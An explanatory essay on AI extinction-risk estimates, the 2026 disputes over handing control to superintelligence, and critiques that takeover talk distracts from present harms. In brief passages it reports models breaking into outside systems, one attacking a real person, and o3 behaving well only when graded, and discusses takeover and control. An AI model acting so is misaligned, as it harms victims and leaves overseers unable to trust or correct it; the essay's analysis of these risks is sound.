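Experts give much higher probabilities when the threshold for a catastrophe is lower. The median LEAP expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. On average, the experts gave misaligned AI about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe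 by 2030 if companies and governments did nothing new, and 9% if they took practical precautions. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so neither figure is an estimate of extinction risk.

### Individual estimates and the dispute of September 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The statement gave no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

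Many people first heard such probabilities in September 2026. On 7 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two colleagues publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that employees are more concerned the more senior they are.

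Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* put the audience for Coxon's post at over 110 million views, and pointed out that influential figures had been giving similar odds for years. The estimates don't all refer to the same outcome:

| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| Elon Musk, founder of the AI developer xAI | February 2025 | Up to 20% | "Annihilation" |
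| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |

Amodei gives the highest estimate, but for the broadest outcome, which could include a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power. Hubinger's estimate may be the most alarming because it covers only extinction within ten years.

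Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. According to Veiga, he warned that without more work on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. His plan included independent evaluators inside AI companies and coordination between governments, including China's. Altman supported slower development but not a halt, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Martindale's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia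 makes most of the chips AI runs on, called the worries "made up".

### Carlsmith's calculation

Individual experts rarely explain how they reached their estimates. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI is an exception, since he gave a probability for each of his six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build powerful agents that plan, and can afford to | 65% | 65% |
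| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still seem worth deploying | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed agents seek power in highly damaging ways | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until people permanently lose nearly all their power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A reader who thinks alignment is harder than Carlsmith did might raise the probability of the third premise from 40% to 80%, which doubles the total to 10.3%. Lowering it to 10% instead reduces the total to 1.3%. Carlsmith's probability for the first premise now looks too low, given how far agents have come since 2021, but raising it to 95% only brings the total to 7.5%.

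Changing a single premise can raise the total to at most 13%, by making one of the 40% premises certain. Someone who estimates 70% or 90% has to disagree with Carlsmith on several premises.

Critics of Carlsmith's estimate often distrust his method of splitting the claim into many steps. This tends to lower the answer because few people like to call any step nearly certain. The steps may also share causes. If alignment turns out to be very hard, for example, both damaging behaviour and failed attempts to correct it become more likely. Carlsmith's probabilities are supposed to allow for this because each assumes the earlier premises, but it is hard to imagine a world in which four uncertain things have already happened and then judge the fifth. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.

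### Where the positions diverge

The basic argument that a superintelligence would take control has four claims: people can build one, it would have reason to seek power, it could get power, and people would fail to prevent it. Much of the disagreement among experts is about which of these claims are true.

| Position | Who holds it | View of the four claims |
|---|---|---|
| Near-certain doom | Yudkowsky and Soares | All four are close to certain with anything like present methods |
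| Serious but manageable risk | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | The first three are plausible, but better designs and regulation could make the fourth false |
| Victory for whoever builds it first | Strategists who expect an AI arms race | The first and third are true, but the builders stay in control |
| Loss of influence without a takeover | Kulveit and colleagues | The second isn't needed |
| AI as a tool | Yann LeCun, Steven Pinker | The second is false unless designers are foolish |
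| AI as normal technology | Narayanan and Kapoor | The third is doubtful, because people can limit access and adoption is slow |
| No intelligence explosion | David Thorstad | The first may be true eventually, but a rapid leap is unlikely |

Amadori and colleagues divide expert opinion into three groups: people who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest, people who expect the superintelligence to escape control, and people who expect AI to replace a lot of human work but change the world less drastically. The first two groups make similar forecasts about progress but disagree about whether anyone could control the result, so evidence that AI is advancing quickly can't show which group is right.

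Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a misaligned superintelligence could end human civilisation. But he is trying to develop AI that explains the world without pursuing goals, and Russell wants machines that remain unsure what people want. Both projects would be pointless if catastrophe were nearly certain. Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to get only one chance to align a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and to fail, though they don't claim that alignment is impossible in principle.

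People at the low end of the scale can have unrelated reasons for their estimates. Pinker and Thorstad are both sceptics, but proof that AI systems seek power would undermine Pinker's position and hardly affect Thorstad's. Marcus accepts more of the argument than either of them, and mainly denies that anyone has shown how a takeover would lead to extinction. Huang's remark is hard to classify because it doesn't identify a faulty step in the argument.

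Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those contacted, and found that their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The other saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

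The least worried experts were also the least familiar with research on AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts better would help. He may be right, but it could also be that people who are already worried have more reason to read the research. Only about ten of his respondents were safety researchers.

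Field also found some common ground among respondents. Although 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

### What moves the numbers

The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of AI risk. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI, and those who were first shown the odds of rare events gave answers nearly a million times lower than the others did. People used to percentages may say "1%" when they mean "very unlikely", even though they wouldn't put the odds of being struck by lightning at one in a hundred. Experts are probably less susceptible, particularly if they already had a figure in mind, but nobody knows how much less.

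A vague question also lets each respondent imagine a different event. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven later regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen. Grace replies that the answers still help test the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried. The survey is much better evidence that some AI researchers are worried than it is for any particular estimate of the risk.

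Estimates also depend on who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% before the event, ten times the researchers' median. The 2022 tournament had a similar problem. About 42% of its experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out.

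The AI Impacts survey is less open to this criticism. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and almost everyone who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else, so a high turnout among worried researchers can't explain that figure. But 85% of the people invited didn't take part, and nobody knows how they would have answered.

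Financial interests may also influence what experts say. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion when its staff issued their warnings, and some people took Hubinger's post for marketing. Huang had at least as much reason to play down the danger, because a slowdown would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. A financial motive is less likely for Coxon, who gave up his job. Marks's remark about senior staff is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic's founders started the company out of concern about AI safety and hired people who shared that concern.

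Experts also read one another's estimates, so ten people who say 10% after hearing Hinton say it haven't made ten independent judgements. According to Axios, people inside AI companies can use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about something that has never happened. Outsiders take it for a measured risk, like the failure rate of an aircraft.

A weather forecaster who says "10% chance of rain" on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about ten of them. Nobody can do this for human extinction, so forecasters have tried to judge each other by their predictions of nearer events. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that had known answers by 2025. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%,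 that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

That result supports the experts' view of progress, but not necessarily their view of risk. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and the most accurate individuals were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest. The most and least worried participants also gave similar answers to most short-term questions, so few events in the next several years would prove either side wrong.

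Surviving the next decade would do little to settle the argument. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction in that time at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and an onlooker considers them equally credible. Both forecasters think survival is likely, the first at 90% and the second at 99.9%. If humanity is still here ten years later, the onlooker should therefore raise the weight on the second forecaster's view only from 50% to about 53%. Evidence about the separate steps to a takeover can shift opinion much faster. For example, the two sides could agree in advance on a test of whether a capable agent gives up access it no longer needs, provided that the agent couldn't tell it was a test.

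## Should people ever hand control to a superintelligence willingly?

Most AI leaders who have discussed this in public say no, at least if control means governing. But their companies sell systems that make more decisions on their own every year, and some people who work on AI safety think a well-designed superintelligence should eventually be in charge.

A handover, unlike a takeover, doesn't require the system to disobey anyone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a handover as happening "gently, and by choice". An obedient system could end up running a country because people kept asking it to. Progress on alignment would make a takeover less likely but a handover more tempting, since people would have better reasons to trust the system.

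### The case for handover

Supporters of handing over control often begin with self-driving cars. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report, summarises their argument that once statistics show automated cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country and automated cars would kill 200. If the government bans automated cars to keep people in control, 800 more people die each year. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can tell which of the 1,000 people would have lived.

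Supporters apply the same reasoning to curing diseases and preventing disasters. They argue that if AI demonstrably does these things better than any person, refusing to let it decide is irrational or even unethical.

Requiring a person to approve each of an AI's decisions is only a partial solution. Suppose an AI system diagnoses 98% of patients correctly and a doctor 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When only one of them is right, it is the AI about 84% of the time. A doctor who overruled the system whenever they disagreed would reduce its accuracy from 98% to 90%. The doctor could improve on the system only by knowing when to overrule it.

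Scott Alexander has described several ways people could hand over control. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, understands him to favour the one he calls "God", in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". If the AI understood and shared human values, its choices might serve people better than their own.

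The comparison with cars is less convincing for government. People mostly agree on what a car is for, and they can count deaths within a year. A government also has to decide what to aim for, such as how much freedom to give up for safety. The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" keep people safe by taking away most of their freedom.

### The case against handover

One objection to handing over control would apply even if the AI never made a mistake. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei compares government by AI to autocracy and argues that more efficient decisions by a central authority wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. On this view, people should be able to help make and change the laws they live under, and better health or growth can't make up for losing that ability.

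Citizens could vote for a handover, but Teslo asks how most of humanity would consent. A vote in one country wouldn't give the system any right to govern another, and it would also bind people who weren't yet born. Ordinarily, those people could vote in later elections, but a permanent handover would make those elections pointless.

Whether the handover is permanent also affects how many lives it can be expected to save. Suppose there is a 95% chance that an AI running a country's health policy would save 1,000 lives a year, and a 5% chance that a hidden flaw would make it cause 20,000 deaths a year. The table compares the results over 50 years if people can cancel a bad arrangement after one year and if they can't.

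| Arrangement | If the system is good | If it is flawed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can cancel it after a year | 50,000 lives saved | 20,000 lives lost | 46,500 lives saved |
| Permanent | 50,000 lives saved | 1,000,000 lives lost | 2,500 lives lost |

The same system can be an excellent choice for a trial period but a bad one for permanent control. A trial needs more than a legal right to cancel, because people must still be able to do the work themselves. In the earlier example of a central bank that relied on AI for twenty years, nobody on the staff had ever set an interest rate. A country could prevent this by having people continue to make some of the decisions, but if they made worse decisions than the AI, the country would lose some of the lives or money that the handover was meant to save.

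People must also notice that the system is flawed. They can judge a car's safety from millions of similar trips. If a million trips pass without a death, the chance of a death per trip is very probably below about three in a million. A national government offers far fewer trials. After twenty years under an AI without a disaster, people could conclude with the same confidence only that the yearly chance of one was below about 14%. The record would be even weaker evidence if the system behaved well because people were grading it, as the late version of o3 did in the tests by Højmark and colleagues.

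People can sometimes check judgement that is better than their own. Someone who could never have found a mathematical proof can have a computer verify every step. But no such procedure can establish whether a pension reform is wise, because its effects take decades to appear and people disagree about which effects are good. Other AI systems could review the decision, but then people would have to know whether to trust those systems.

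If the "God" version worked, an AI that fully shared human values might also value self-government and hand much of the control back. But people would then govern themselves only with its permission.

### The dispute of November 2026

In a lecture at Harvard University in October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that the AI industry has largely accepted a future in which machines take more and more control of companies and governments. He called this the "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry don't agree that this future is good but "share the intuition that it is inevitable". He told the audience that he despised the idea. On 18 November OpenAI published an essay based on the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with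 a note that the views were Ball's own.

Other executives made similar statements that month. Altman said that if curing cancer meant having to "lose all agency and control and voice in the future", that was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

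Neither man named Anthropic, but three days later Mills reported that such remarks targeted a view common inside the company, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely. Mills also cited an Anthropic slide from several years earlier describing its vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

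Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify sacrificing "legitimacy or self-determination". He called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He distinguished this from letting AI complete particular tasks from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He had mixed views on automating such tasks, but thought more automation was "clearly desirable in many cases" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

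He also accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, sided with him against the slogans. Axios stood by its story.

Amodei's earlier remarks partly supported Mills. In a February 2026 interview with *The New York Times*, he said people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he offered this economy as only one possibility and said the system's decisions could be based on human values. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.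 None of this amounts to giving up free will, but it makes his distinction between governing and completing tasks less clear than his denial suggested.

Outside observers disagree about the denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing can reasonably be read as supporting handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. That estimate is a personal impression rather than a survey result, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks.

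Amodei and Altman have taken similar public positions. Altman told a conference that month that gradually handing over society's future would be a "terrible idea", the same words Amodei used about government by AI. Their companies also had commercial reasons to say so. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time a week before the Axios report, and its rivals could gain by presenting themselves as defenders of human control.

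### Is a handover inevitable?

An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that after superintelligence "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go". He still thought it much better than everyone dying, the outcome he feared most. Someone could share both his prediction and his preference for the lesser evil without wanting a handover at all.

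Ball's main evidence against the prediction is employment. He argues that if someone who held this view five or ten years ago had heard what AI could do in 2026, they would have expected far more joblessness than there is. That is a fair point about the speed of change, but Epoch AI's tests suggest that AI still can't do all of the work, which may be why people have kept their jobs. If so, current employment is weak evidence about what happens once AI can. Ball acknowledges that he could be wrong, and says that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned.

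Competition could therefore lead to a handover that hardly anyone chose, as in gradual disempowerment. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) gives much the same reasons as Kulveit and colleagues for warning that people can be losing power even while they still vote.

### When tasks add up to policy

Amodei's distinction works well for a single task with an agreed purpose. If a laboratory asks an AI system to design a drug, people still decide which disease to treat, whether to approve the drug and who should pay for it.

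The distinction is harder to maintain when one system does the same task millions of times. Suppose a company adjusts its automated cars to drive slightly faster, which saves 30 seconds on each trip and causes one extra death in every 100 million trips. No passenger would notice, but in a country where the cars make 100 million trips a day, the adjustment would save more than 800,000 hours and kill one more person daily. Legislatures make this kind of decision when they set speed limits. If the AI chose the adjustment itself, it would be making traffic policy, even though people had only asked it to drive.

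An AI can also gain control through a combination of separate tasks. A city might let AI plan its bus routes, assign police patrols, rank applications for public housing and draft the budget. Each decision could be sensible and open to appeal, but together they would determine which neighbourhoods thrive, and residents who disliked the result would have no single decision to appeal. The mayor could overrule the AI in principle, but changing the bus routes would disrupt the housing plan that the AI had based on them. One of Ball's principles is that people should be able to trace high-stakes actions by AI to a responsible person or organisation. This would help after an accident, but less when the harm came from thousands of decisions that were each defensible.

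Amodei makes his own exception for AI that builds AI. He gives writing software as an example of a task, but says people may want limits on using AI to develop its successors. He doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one leading model after another fully autonomously. The Straits Times points out that he didn't say where the limit should be, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Anthropic's filing for its share sale. A system that designs its successor helps determine what later systems will do, even if it never takes part in government.

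Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects to the distinction for a different reason, arguing that replacing people with machines is itself undemocratic because nobody voted for it and people wouldn't if they had the chance. Nobody voted for electric motors either, but those didn't threaten to make most workers unnecessary. If AI does make them unnecessary, automating one task after another could take away much of people's influence over government, even if the AI never governs.

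Whether people can still understand, challenge and reverse the combined result of what they have delegated is a more useful test than whether the AI governs. Automated driving could pass this test if the public set the trade-off between speed and safety and could change it. Letting an AI distribute a country's income would probably fail, even if someone called it a task rather than governing.

### Proposals for keeping people in charge

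On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Pachocki had already put forward this measure, which tracks how well a model predicts text.

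Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later. He offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of models' progress and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. That would be unfortunate, because reinforcement learning appears to be the stage that teaches models to please their graders. A better measure could solve these problems, but people could still delegate too much to a system that stayed below the limit, for example by letting a model that isn't superintelligent run a housing office that nobody checks.

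Microsoft's draft code of conduct covers how its models behave once they have a job to do. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if they can only complete it by working around the rules. The models that broke into outside systems in the summer did the opposite. But Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training when it published it in September, so there is no evidence that models would follow it under pressure. Even a model that followed the code perfectly would accept all the authority its users chose to give it.

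Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. Amodei also singles out decisions about life, but as a reason to rely on AI when it performs better. The two views are compatible if oversight means that people set the rules and review the results, but they conflict if a person must approve every decision, which is impossible when a car has half a second to brake. Amodei has also said that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first, which would be much harder to reconcile with the Pope's position.

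The Pope added that many of the ethical principles are already known and that the world needs institutions, particularly international ones, to apply them. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research wants companies to tell governments how much of their AI development they have automated. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that people can stay in control by using aligned AI systems to monitor and restrain misaligned ones. Mowshowitz objects that this would require a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce.

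Mowshowitz thinks that every alternative to handover proposed so far is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all. Altman and Brockman say they would rather not build it than surrender control, but competition makes that promise hard to keep. A company that stopped alone would leave the decision to its rivals, and no agreement yet commits them to stop too.

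## Does talk of takeover draw attention from present harms?

Reading about an AI takeover doesn't seem to make people care less about the harm AI already does. It is much less clear whether such talk has diverted money, expertise and lawmakers' time from those harms, because hardly anyone has measured it.

Critics have complained for years that talk of takeover draws attention from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, recounted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics point to harms such as biased software, fraud, deepfake pornography, surveillance and programs that dictate the pace of warehouse work. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Mills (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made the same complaint in November 2026.

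### Four claims in one

Critics often make four claims at once, and any of them could be true without the others. A company could profit from warnings that are correct, for example, and a baseless scare might leave people just as worried about fraud as before. Different evidence bears on each claim:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The takeover scenario is unfounded | A faulty step in the argument, or capable systems that reliably accept limits | Systems that take access nobody gave them or resist correction |
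| It crowds out concern for present harms | People worry less about these harms after reading about takeover | Their concern stays the same or rises |
| It serves the companies' interests | Warnings bring companies investment or influence they wouldn't otherwise have had | Warnings lead to falling share prices or stricter rules |
| It steers law towards speculative dangers | Laws, staff and budgets move away from present harms | Work on present harms continues or grows |

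### A review of the academic case

Most of this dispute takes place in newspapers and online, but Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined how academics argue that AI could escape human control. On 27 September 2024 they searched two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for articles that mention AI together with phrases such as "human extinction". After removing duplicates, they had 188 articles. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after a closer reading. At least two of the three researchers read each of those 81.

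Many of these papers define AI by comparing it with people, often through the Turing test or games such as chess and Go, and treat success in a narrow contest as a sign of general ability. Definitions of AGI are vague. Many papers also describe dangerous AI as conscious, sentient or self-aware, but they tend to assume that machines will acquire these qualities rather than show how they would.

Calculated probabilities and dates are also common. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Another speculates that agents built on language models could reduce the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make guesses look objective and give their authors undeserved authority.

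Almost none of the papers discuss the economic, political or physical conditions that AI depends on, such as investment, chips and the ownership of data centres. They present AI as an independent agent that simply becomes more capable. Thorstad is an exception because he considers physical limits and bottlenecks. Another paper compares runaway AI to a corporate economy that already manipulates people for profit.

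Bareis and colleagues recommend paying less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how AI is embedded in society now, including who owns it, what infrastructure it needs and who regulates it. They also suggest questions to ask about any paper on the subject, such as whether it slips from discussing AI to discussing AGI and whether its authors gain from the attention.

Bareis and colleagues make a strong point about missing conditions, since an AI can't take over without hardware, electricity and some way to get access to both. Their criticism of papers about consciousness doesn't apply to Carlsmith's or Bostrom's arguments, which concern only what a system can do and what it aims for. They describe most of their findings with words like "many" and "almost no", so readers can't tell how common each fault is. Even if every paper argued badly, the conclusion could still be true.

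The search is also more than two years old and predates *AI 2027*, the intrusions of summer 2026 and METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up research. It also predates Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 account of gradual disempowerment, which is largely about wages, taxes and armies, the kind of social conditions that the review found missing. The review covers only peer-reviewed articles, so it leaves out the books and online essays where much of the debate takes place.

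### Ideology and power

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres ask why companies want to build AGI at all. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which aims to enhance people through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who might live far in the future. Gebru and Torres trace the thinking behind AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that that movement's discriminatory attitudes survive among people building AGI, who use the language of safety to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups. According to Time, they think these ideologies lead followers to tolerate inequality and poverty if doing so makes safe AI even slightly more likely.

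Longtermism could draw attention from present harms because it counts the lives of people who might exist in the future. If a trillion people might live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on average. Compared with that, an injustice to a few thousand workers can look small. But a takeover in the next decade would be a concern even without longtermism, because its victims would include people alive now. With a world population of about eight billion, even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

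An idea's origins also don't show whether it is true. Wiener reached a similar worry by thinking about a checkers program. Some critics of the ideology also take the risk of extinction seriously. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. He co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

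James O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, in the magazine *Noema*, focuses more on power than on ideology. He argues that company leaders warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology, and so present themselves as indispensable guardians, a role that conveniently requires huge investment and little regulation. In his account, questions about working conditions or biased software then become abstract puzzles about controlling a machine that doesn't exist.

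One of O'Sullivan's examples is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set aside talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with profit. The episode supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. People who fear a takeover could also cite it as a reason not to trust companies to stop in time.

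The dispute of September 2026 produced similar criticism. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because tech executives gave their warnings just as opposition was growing to data centres and AI in classrooms. In her view, it hardly matters whether the executives believe what they say, since talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid addressing known harms.

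The science writer Philip Ball (2026) thinks Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published the same day, he complains that interviewers didn't ask Coxon for more detail about how extinction would happen, or ask Hubinger where his 10% came from. He also cites Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy, who says existential warnings can create a smokescreen for real dangers whether or not anyone intends it.

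When OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, news reports widely described them as having "gone rogue". Philip Ball argues that this wording obscured the company's responsibility. He quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that engineers had switched off safeguards and accidentally left open a route to the internet. She says that OpenAI "did not have proper security measures in place".

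Mitchell is right to hold the company responsible, but poor security only partly explains what happened. In replays of the British incident, Anthropic's model often attacked even after acknowledging that doing so would harm a real person. Better security would have protected the victim, but it would not have corrected the model's behaviour.

Some critics go further and argue that every AI catastrophe would require human failings, such as carelessness or greed, so people should work on those and devote little effort to takeover scenarios. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that people might need to study the scenarios to find out which failings matter most. If "human failing" covers every decision that could ever lead to disaster, the claim is trivially true and gives no guidance.

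### Are the warnings marketing?

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus claims that a decade of talk about doom has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. Every time someone says that AI will kill everyone, he writes, investors "toss in billions more". He adds that the warnings drowned out many calmer predictions. Michael Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning of extinction also advertises the product's power.

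Investment in AI and alarm about it have grown together. Swoboda and colleagues cite a report that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they suggest a simpler explanation: ChatGPT's success attracted investors and also made people worry about where the technology was heading. Nobody has shown how much companies would have raised without the warnings.

Other evidence doesn't fit well with the theory that the warnings are a sales pitch. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell during the warnings of September 2026, although a few days of trading can't show the long-term effect. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that regarded such warnings as good publicity would have had little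 reason to do this.

Some insiders, including Coxon, have also given up jobs to speak out. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk more freely about the dangers. Coxon wrote that executives often tone down their fears for the press. Resigning is good evidence that these people are sincere, but not that they are right. It also doesn't refute Marcus's claim, since he accepts that many of them mean what they say. His claim is about the effect of their warnings, which can attract investors even when they are sincere.

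Philip Ball's essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI* goes further and describes extinction by AI as a story that the industry itself has imposed. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that Butler, Turing and Wiener all discussed machines escaping human control long before the present companies existed. Ball is more convincing on the narrower point that journalists tend to assume the people who build AI also know best what it will do to society, which gives the companies a great deal of influence over the debate.

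### Testing the effect on public concern

The claim that talk of takeover crowds out concern about present harms is easiest to test on individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from the first half of 2024. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

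In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated harms and benefits of AI.

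As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms. The first row compares the third experiment with the first, and the other two rows compare it with the second.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
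|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

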